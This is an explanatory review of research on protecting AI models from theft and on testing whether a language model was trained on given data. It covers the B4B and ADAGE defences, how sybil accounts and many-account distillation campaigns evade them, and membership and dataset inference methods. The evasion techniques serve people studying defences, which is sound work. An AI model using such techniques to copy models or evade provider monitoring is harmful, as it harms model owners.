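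The most striking result is the drop in the copy's accuracy from 68.1% to 12.0%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But a copy made with half as many queries scored 35.7%, so the second 50,000 answers made the copy worse. The 12.0% figure applies to a thief who keeps training on spoiled answers, and 35.7% is a safer measure of the protection. The defence was weaker still against LAION queries, where the copy scored 41.0%. This test is probably more realistic, because the ImageNet queries came from the victim's own training data.

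The copied encoders were useless on both Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST, they reached about 70% accuracy, which is lower than a linear classifier achieves on the raw pixels without any encoder. On SVHN, they reached 20%, about the same as always answering with the most common digit.

Stricter settings of β gave uneven results. Lowering β from 80% to 50% reduced the CIFAR10 accuracy of the copy made with 50,000 queries from 35.7% to 15.5%, but at 30% the copy's accuracy rose to 30.8%. More noise should not produce a better copy, so differences of this size between settings may be partly due to chance in training. At 30%, the defence also began to affect honest users, whose accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to 88.1%.

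### Several accounts

Splitting 100,000 ImageNet queries between two accounts raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 12.0% to 39.6%. Accuracy was between 32% and 34% with three to five accounts, and 26.6% with six. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that extra accounts make theft less practical, and that ten would leave the thief with no usable data.

That conclusion follows from the budget of 100,000 queries, which ten accounts use up because each uses 10,000 to learn the translation. With 250,000 queries, the number the thief used in the earlier extraction experiments, ten accounts would have 150,000 left. The researchers also chose the 10,000 figure themselves and do not show that a thief would need so many. Even in their example, the first account's 10,000 vectors need no translation and remain available for training.

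The results show that translation made the stolen copy worse in these runs. Six accounts with 16,700 queries each should attract much less noise than one account with 100,000, yet they still produced a poor copy. But the downward trend from two accounts to six may not continue with larger budgets.

### Honest users with broad needs

Each honest user in the main experiments had one narrow task. The team also measured coverage for pictures of 118 dog breeds, and it fell between the coverage for CIFAR10 and for the full ImageNet. A company that builds a search engine for web images would send images much more like those in LAION, which filled a large share of the buckets, so B4B would treat the company as if it were stealing the model.

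A customer with several narrow tasks could have the same problem, because coverage adds up over the life of an account. If three tasks each fill a separate 25% of the buckets, any one alone would lead B4B to add almost no noise, but together they bring the account to 75%, where σ is 0.42 and accuracy is close to collapse. Opening an account for each task would solve this, but the three sets of vectors would be incompatible.

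Incompatibility between accounts is a loss for some customers. Two departments with separate accounts could not search each other's collections, and a firm that changed accounts would have to encode everything again. The affine transformation could also harm search within one account. Search engines usually rank documents by the angle or distance between vectors, and a general affine transformation changes both. The experiments measured the accuracy of linear classifiers, which these changes don't affect, so they don't show that B4B would preserve search quality. Search is the main use of the commercial text embeddings that Tamber and colleagues copied. Shuffling would be safer for search because it preserves angles and distances.

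B4B protects the encoder as a whole, but it has no way to protect one valuable part of it. Someone who wants the encoder's abilities only for medical images, for example, can stay in one region of the embedding space and will look just like an honest customer.

### The same idea for graphs

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) extends the approach to graph neural networks, which take networks of linked items, such as research papers with shared authors, and predict something about each item. An algorithm divides the training graph into communities, which are groups of items with more links among themselves than to the rest. These communities replace the buckets, and the provider counts the share τ of them that an account's queries have reached.

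If the model returns embeddings, the provider adds noise using B4B's formula. If it returns class probabilities, small amounts of noise would usually leave the top class unchanged, and a thief can learn from that class alone. The provider instead swaps the top class with a random one, with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(η(1 − 2τ)))

With η = 10, as in the experiments, the answer is wrong about 2% of the time when an account has reached 30% of the communities, half the time at 50%, and almost always at 90%.

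On a network of 3,025 research papers, a thief who could see the class probabilities needed only 226 queries to build a copy with 88.5% accuracy. With ADAGE, the copy's accuracy was 36.9%, little better than guessing among three classes. Honest users who stayed within one community got answers that were between 87% and 89% accurate, compared with 90.0% for the unprotected model.

Xu and colleagues also tested thieves who know about the defence. Repeating each query up to 200 times and averaging the answers hardly helped. With 2,000 repetitions the copy improved but was still about 14% less accurate than one made without the defence, and the provider could prevent this improvement by always adding the same noise for the same query. Knowing the communities helped less than 2,000 repetitions did, but it required no extra queries. When a thief knew exactly which communities the provider was counting,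 a copy made from embeddings reached 55.2% accuracy, compared with 32.0% for an ordinary thief and 87.3% without the defence.

ADAGE reuses B4B's transformations against sybil accounts, but only where the model returns vectors. A class label has no coordinates to shuffle, and it must mean the same thing to every customer. For models that return labels, Xu and colleagues use other measures, such as identity checks by a trusted third party or proof-of-work. They accept that honest users with very diverse queries will receive stronger penalties, and they claim only to make theft less attractive by making it cost more than training a similar model from scratch.

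### Copying language models through thousands of accounts

Language models sold through an API return text, and companies now report copying on a much larger scale than in the experiments with encoders. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The article also describes a later accusation that operators affiliated with Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

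Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic is an interested party, and outsiders can't check its attributions from the published figures. The NSA, CISA and FBI make the same general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Their advisory names six companies and describes how they spread requests over many providers and routes so that no single provider sees the whole operation.

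B4B's record of each account would help little against the February campaigns, which averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account. If each exchange were a query to a B4B encoder, the average account could fill at most 16% of the 4,096 buckets, and B4B would add noise of about 0.00002. Alibaba's accounts were busier, each making up to about 850 exchanges per day at the peak, but bans ended those records early. When Anthropic shut down a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

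With so many accounts, nearly all the protection would have to come from the transformations, and these have no obvious counterpart for text. An encoder can transform its vectors differently for each customer, but a chatbot has to answer everyone in the same readable language, so a copier can pool answers from 20,000 accounts without converting them first. Gradual noise is also hard to apply to text, because a slightly altered line of code may not run, while a classifier can still use a slightly altered vector.

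The assumption about coverage holds up worst, because Anthropic describes nearly the reverse of the pattern B4B is designed to detect. The signs of copying were huge volume in a few areas, very repetitive prompts, and a focus on the skills most valuable for training, such as coding and using software tools. The accused laboratories already had capable models and wanted particular abilities, like the thief who needs only medical images. Honest users of a chatbot may ask about anything, so a penalty for breadth would fall mainly on them.

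B4B's broader aim, to make copied answers less useful without harming customers, still applies. Anthropic says that Claude now shows a summary of its internal reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Unlike B4B's noise, this change affects every user, as the older fixed defences did, but losing the full reasoning probably harms a reader less than an inaccurate vector harms a classifier. To deal with copying spread across many accounts, the company looks for signs that accounts belong together, tries to trace them to one organisation, and asks suspicious users to verify their identity. A provider that could group accounts in this way could also measure queries per organisation, which would partly satisfy B4B's assumptions.

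Even perfect grouping would miss copying that relies on real users. One network that Anthropic described in February mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In September the company added that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' questions to Claude and kept answers for training. It also said that SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors. In these cases the questions came from people with ordinary purposes, so a provider can hardly distinguish them from honest use by their content.

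## Testing whether a language model was trained on a given dataset

In the disputes described so far, the claimant owned a model and suspected that someone had copied it. Since 2024 the group has also studied claimants who own only data, such as a novelist who suspects that a company trained a language model on her books without permission. She doesn't need to show that anyone copied a model, so it no longer matters that dataset inference can't tell a stolen model from one trained on the same data. Maini, Jia and colleagues adapted the test to this case in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). Only one of the group's two leaders, Dziedzic, co-wrote the paper.

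### Why one text is not enough

The obvious approach is membership inference, which tests one text at a time for whether it was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's training records from new ones using the classifier's predictions. Their attack worked on classifiers trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon, including one trained on hospital discharge records.

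A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Its loss on a passage is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a passage whose tokens get high probabilities has a low loss. A low loss alone is poor evidence that the model was trained on a passage, because unseen text full of clichés can have a low loss too. A method called Min-K% Prob therefore uses only the least probable tokens in a passage, on the theory that text the model was trained on contains fewer tokens with very low probabilities.

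Researchers usually score such methods by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, a test set whose training texts are Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and whose unseen texts date from 2023 or later. Maini and colleagues repeated the test with Wikipedia texts from the official training and validation sets of the Pile, a public text collection, and the AUC was about 0.5.

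They then replaced WikiMIA's older pages with pages from the Pile's validation data, which was not in the models' training data. The AUC was still 0.7, so the method was detecting older articles, whether or not the model had trained on them.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how easily training texts in WikiMIA can be identified without using the model. They searched each text for dates and guessed that it was training data if it mentioned nothing from 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, this found 52.3% of the training texts, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A simple classifier based on word counts found 94.7% at the same rate. Their blind methods beat the best reported attacks on all eight test sets they examined, though by less than a percentage point on three.

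It is hard to tell whether a single text was in the training data because a large model is typically trained on each text only once, among trillions of tokens. The toy model for classifiers illustrated the same problem.

### Combining many weak signals

As with images, weak signals add up over many texts. The owner provides a suspect set, such as passages from her published books, and a held-out set of similar passages that the developer can't have seen. The arbiter then goes through these steps:

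1. Divide both sets into halves, A and B.
2. Run the texts through the suspect model and calculate 52 membership scores for each. These include the loss, Min-K% Prob, the change in loss after adding typos or swapping in synonyms, and comparisons with other models' losses.
3. On the A halves, fit a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts. This gives each score a weight.
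4. Apply the weights to the B halves, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the held-out texts.

The regression is necessary because no single score works on every dataset. Swapping synonyms, for example, worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than chance on medical abstracts. Using separate halves guards against overfitting, because a regression with 52 scores can nearly always find a combination that separates two particular groups of texts.

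Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 validation texts, the p-value for the 12-billion-parameter model was below 0.1 on all 20 subsets of the Pile. For more than half of the subsets, about 100 texts were enough. To look for false positives, the team compared two 500-text halves of the validation data and found no p-value below 0.1.

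A threshold of 0.1 sounds lenient, but each reported p-value combines ten tests with different random splits into A and B:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

If all ten tests give a p-value of 0.01, the combined value is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 0.096, just below the 0.1 threshold. Ten results of 0.5 combine to 0.999. Even if the ten splits always agreed, data the model was not trained on would fall below 0.1 only about 1% of the time, so a sound test should produce few or no false positives in 20 comparisons. The lack of false positives is reassuring about the calculation, but it is weak evidence of how the test would perform in a real dispute, because the two halves of the validation data came from the same source and an author's published and unpublished work may differ.

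### The trouble with held-out text

Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts as the held-out set. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a final version is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might assign it a higher probability even if it was trained on neither.

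They also point out that publishing a text changes the rest of the internet. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" because that name appears in reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books. This objection is strongest for famous works, since an obscure blog leaves far fewer traces elsewhere.

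Their most general objection is that nobody outside the developer can calculate the false positive rate, because that would require retraining the model without the disputed text to see how it behaves. Testing the existing model on other unseen texts doesn't solve this, because the model might behave oddly on the disputed text by chance.

The group's own experiments confirmed that held-out data is a problem. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They ran the 2024 test on posts the model had not seen, using other unseen posts as the held-out set. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages per post and below 0.001 with ten or more, so the test wrongly identified the posts as training data every time.

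Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in topic between posts. But random shuffling should make such differences harmless on average, so the more basic fault may be that the t-test treats every passage as independent. Five passages about the same holiday provide closer to one passage's worth of evidence than five. If passages from one post also end up in both A and B, the regression can learn that post's quirks, which then reappear in the test. An author with a few long books would have the same problem.

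### Synthetic endings

Zhao and colleagues generate the held-out set. They cut the owner's texts into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune an open language model, Llama 3 8B, on some of them. They then give the model the beginning of each remaining passage, and it writes a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the synthetic ones the held-out set. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the texts worked much worse, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". A small classifier could tell its paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 99.0%, compared with 52.2% for the synthetic endings.

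Even this small difference would mislead the original test, so the arbiter trains two classifiers to distinguish real endings from synthetic ones. One, c_text, sees only the text. The other, c_comb, also sees the suspect model's membership scores. Each gives the probability that an ending is synthetic, and the arbiter tests whether, on average over pairs,

c_comb(synthetic) − c_comb(real) > c_text(synthetic) − c_text(real)

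If the membership scores make the two kinds of ending easier to tell apart, the arbiter concludes that the developer trained the model on the real endings. The table gives the results for the blog and for six of the 16 Pile subsets tested. The AUCs are percentages, first for the text-only classifier and then for the combined one.

| Texts | AUC, training data | p-value | AUC, unseen data | p-value |
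|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 53.8 → 55.6 | 0.01 | 53.8 → 53.9 | 0.13 |
| ArXiv | 53.6 → 59.1 | <0.001 | 53.1 → 53.3 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia | 56.0 → 56.8 | 0.04 | 54.9 → 52.4 | 1.00 |
| FreeLaw | 52.8 → 58.4 | <0.001 | 51.4 → 53.9 | 0.09 |
| GitHub | 53.6 → 55.7 | 0.003 | 53.9 → 55.4 | 0.07 |
| EuroParl | 51.0 → 57.0 | <0.001 | 51.4 → 53.9 | 0.07 |
| StackExchange | 54.3 → 60.1 | <0.001 | 53.0 → 55.0 | 0.06 |

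With a threshold of 0.05, the method gave the right answer for the blog and all 16 subsets. In Zhao and colleagues' own table, four of the p-values for unseen data are between 0.06 and 0.09 (the last four in the table above), although they write that all of them are above 0.1. If p-values for unseen data were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, four or more out of 16 would be this low only about 5% of the time.

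This could be bad luck, or the text-only classifier could be missing some differences in the writing. The method assumes that the classifier detects all of them, so that any further improvement must come from membership. But the classifier is a tiny network trained on 2,000 endings. The suspect model is much better at modeling text, so its loss may help distinguish synthetic endings from real ones even if it was never trained on the real ones.

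Zhao and colleagues guard against one version of this problem, in which generated text has a lower loss because it is often simpler than human writing. They constrain the weights so that the combined classifier can't exploit this difference. But if the generator writes an implausible ending, perhaps in computer code or legal text, it will have a higher loss than the real one, which the test uses as evidence of training. Synthetic endings don't resolve the Harry Potter objection either, since a model trained on many quotations from a book will have a lower loss on the real endings.

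### Random strings already in the data

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. In one, the owner chooses a random string, called a canary, from N equally likely possibilities and hides it in the text before publication. She later ranks all N strings by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the canary, directly or through copies, its rank is random, and the probability that it comes in the top k is at most k/N. Accepting a top 1% rank as proof therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 1%, a bound that can be established without retraining the model. They also accept watermarks, and cases where the model can reproduce a long passage word for word. But canaries and watermarks, like the watermarks for encoders, have to be added before publication.

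Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that many texts already contain suitable strings. Programmers' discussions and code contain many hashes, which are random-looking strings of fixed length that a program computes from a file or message. An MD5 hash, for instance, has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Anyone can generate more such strings, and each could just as well have appeared in the original text.

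The test uses 100 such strings from the suspect set. For each one, the arbiter generates 127 alternatives, puts them into the same surrounding text, and calculates membership scores for all 128 versions. A classifier combines the scores, and the arbiter records where the real string ranks. If the model never saw the real strings, their ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions of these ranks. For example, if 30 of the 100 real strings rank in the top tenth instead of the expected 10, the gap is at least 0.20 and the p-value is below 0.001.

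With a threshold of 0.01, Rossi and colleagues correctly identified every training set they tested. The highest p-value was 0.0031 across three Pythia models and 0.0003 for OLMo 7B, an open model trained on a different public collection, Dolma. In the seven tests on unseen data, p-values ranged from 0.066 to 0.96. Seven tests are too few to measure a false positive rate of around 1%, so the reason to trust the method is mainly that the strings are random. This randomness depends on careful work by the arbiter. When the researchers deliberately generated alternatives that did not match the originals, for example in capitalization, the test produced false positives.

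The main limitation is that many datasets contain hardly any of these strings. The researchers found 13,182 in the Pile's GitHub training data, but only one in its Project Gutenberg books, one in its medical abstracts, and two in Dolma's books. The owner of a programming forum could therefore use the method, but a novelist could not.

Some datasets without hashes contain other content that the test can use instead. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the team changed the numbers in each problem and recalculated the answer. After they fine-tuned a Pythia model on 100 of the original problems, the test gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

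Natural identifiers are also weaker evidence of where the training data came from than Zhang and colleagues' canaries. People copy hashes that identify a version of a program or a file, whereas they have no reason to repeat a meaningless canary. A low p-value therefore shows that the model was probably trained on the strings, but they may not have come from the claimant's website.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

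All of these methods require the model's loss or token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. A court could order a company to provide them, but two outside teams have tried to test models without them.

In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the suspect model on part of the disputed data through the provider's own fine-tuning service and compare its answers before and after. In their experiments, answers changed more when the model had seen the data during its original training. The method's AUC was 0.979 for a small Pythia model, using the Pile's official split.

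They also tested GPT-3.5 on books and got a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for books it had trained on and 0.71 for others. This result is much less convincing, because the books came from BookMIA, where all the unseen books date from 2023 or later. Das and colleagues had separated the seen and unseen books using word counts alone, with an AUC of 91.4%. The method also still needs a held-out set.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, use reference models instead of a held-out set. They take several models that have not trained on the disputed data, fine-tune a copy of each on that data, and check whether the suspect model's answers are closer to those of the originals or the copies. A preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5 shows that the effect of fine-tuning on a model's answers depends on the type of question. After fine-tuning on a set of instructions and answers,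 the model nearly reproduced the expected answer for 869 of 2,136 classification questions, up from 168 before. For questions about a supplied passage, the number rose only from 135 to 151 of 1,773.

Zhou and colleagues report high accuracy, with a few misses in the hardest setting, but the method becomes unreliable if the developer used less than half of the dataset. It also requires reference models that certainly weren't trained on the data. These are easy to find for a recent set of instructions but much harder for a famous novel.

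### Image generators

In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a text. They needed as few as 4 images to detect training data in these generators, though one model required 2,000. They report that comparable diffusion models, which start from noise and gradually remove it, require 200 or more.

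*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of an image collection a developer used, which can matter in an American fair-use case. The method generates synthetic unseen images and treats the suspect set's membership scores as a mixture of scores from used and unused images. For one large generator, the estimated share was off by an average of 5.8 percentage points. But the paper left out collections that the developer hadn't used at all. For those, it refers to ordinary dataset inference, which needs the real held-out images that this method avoids.
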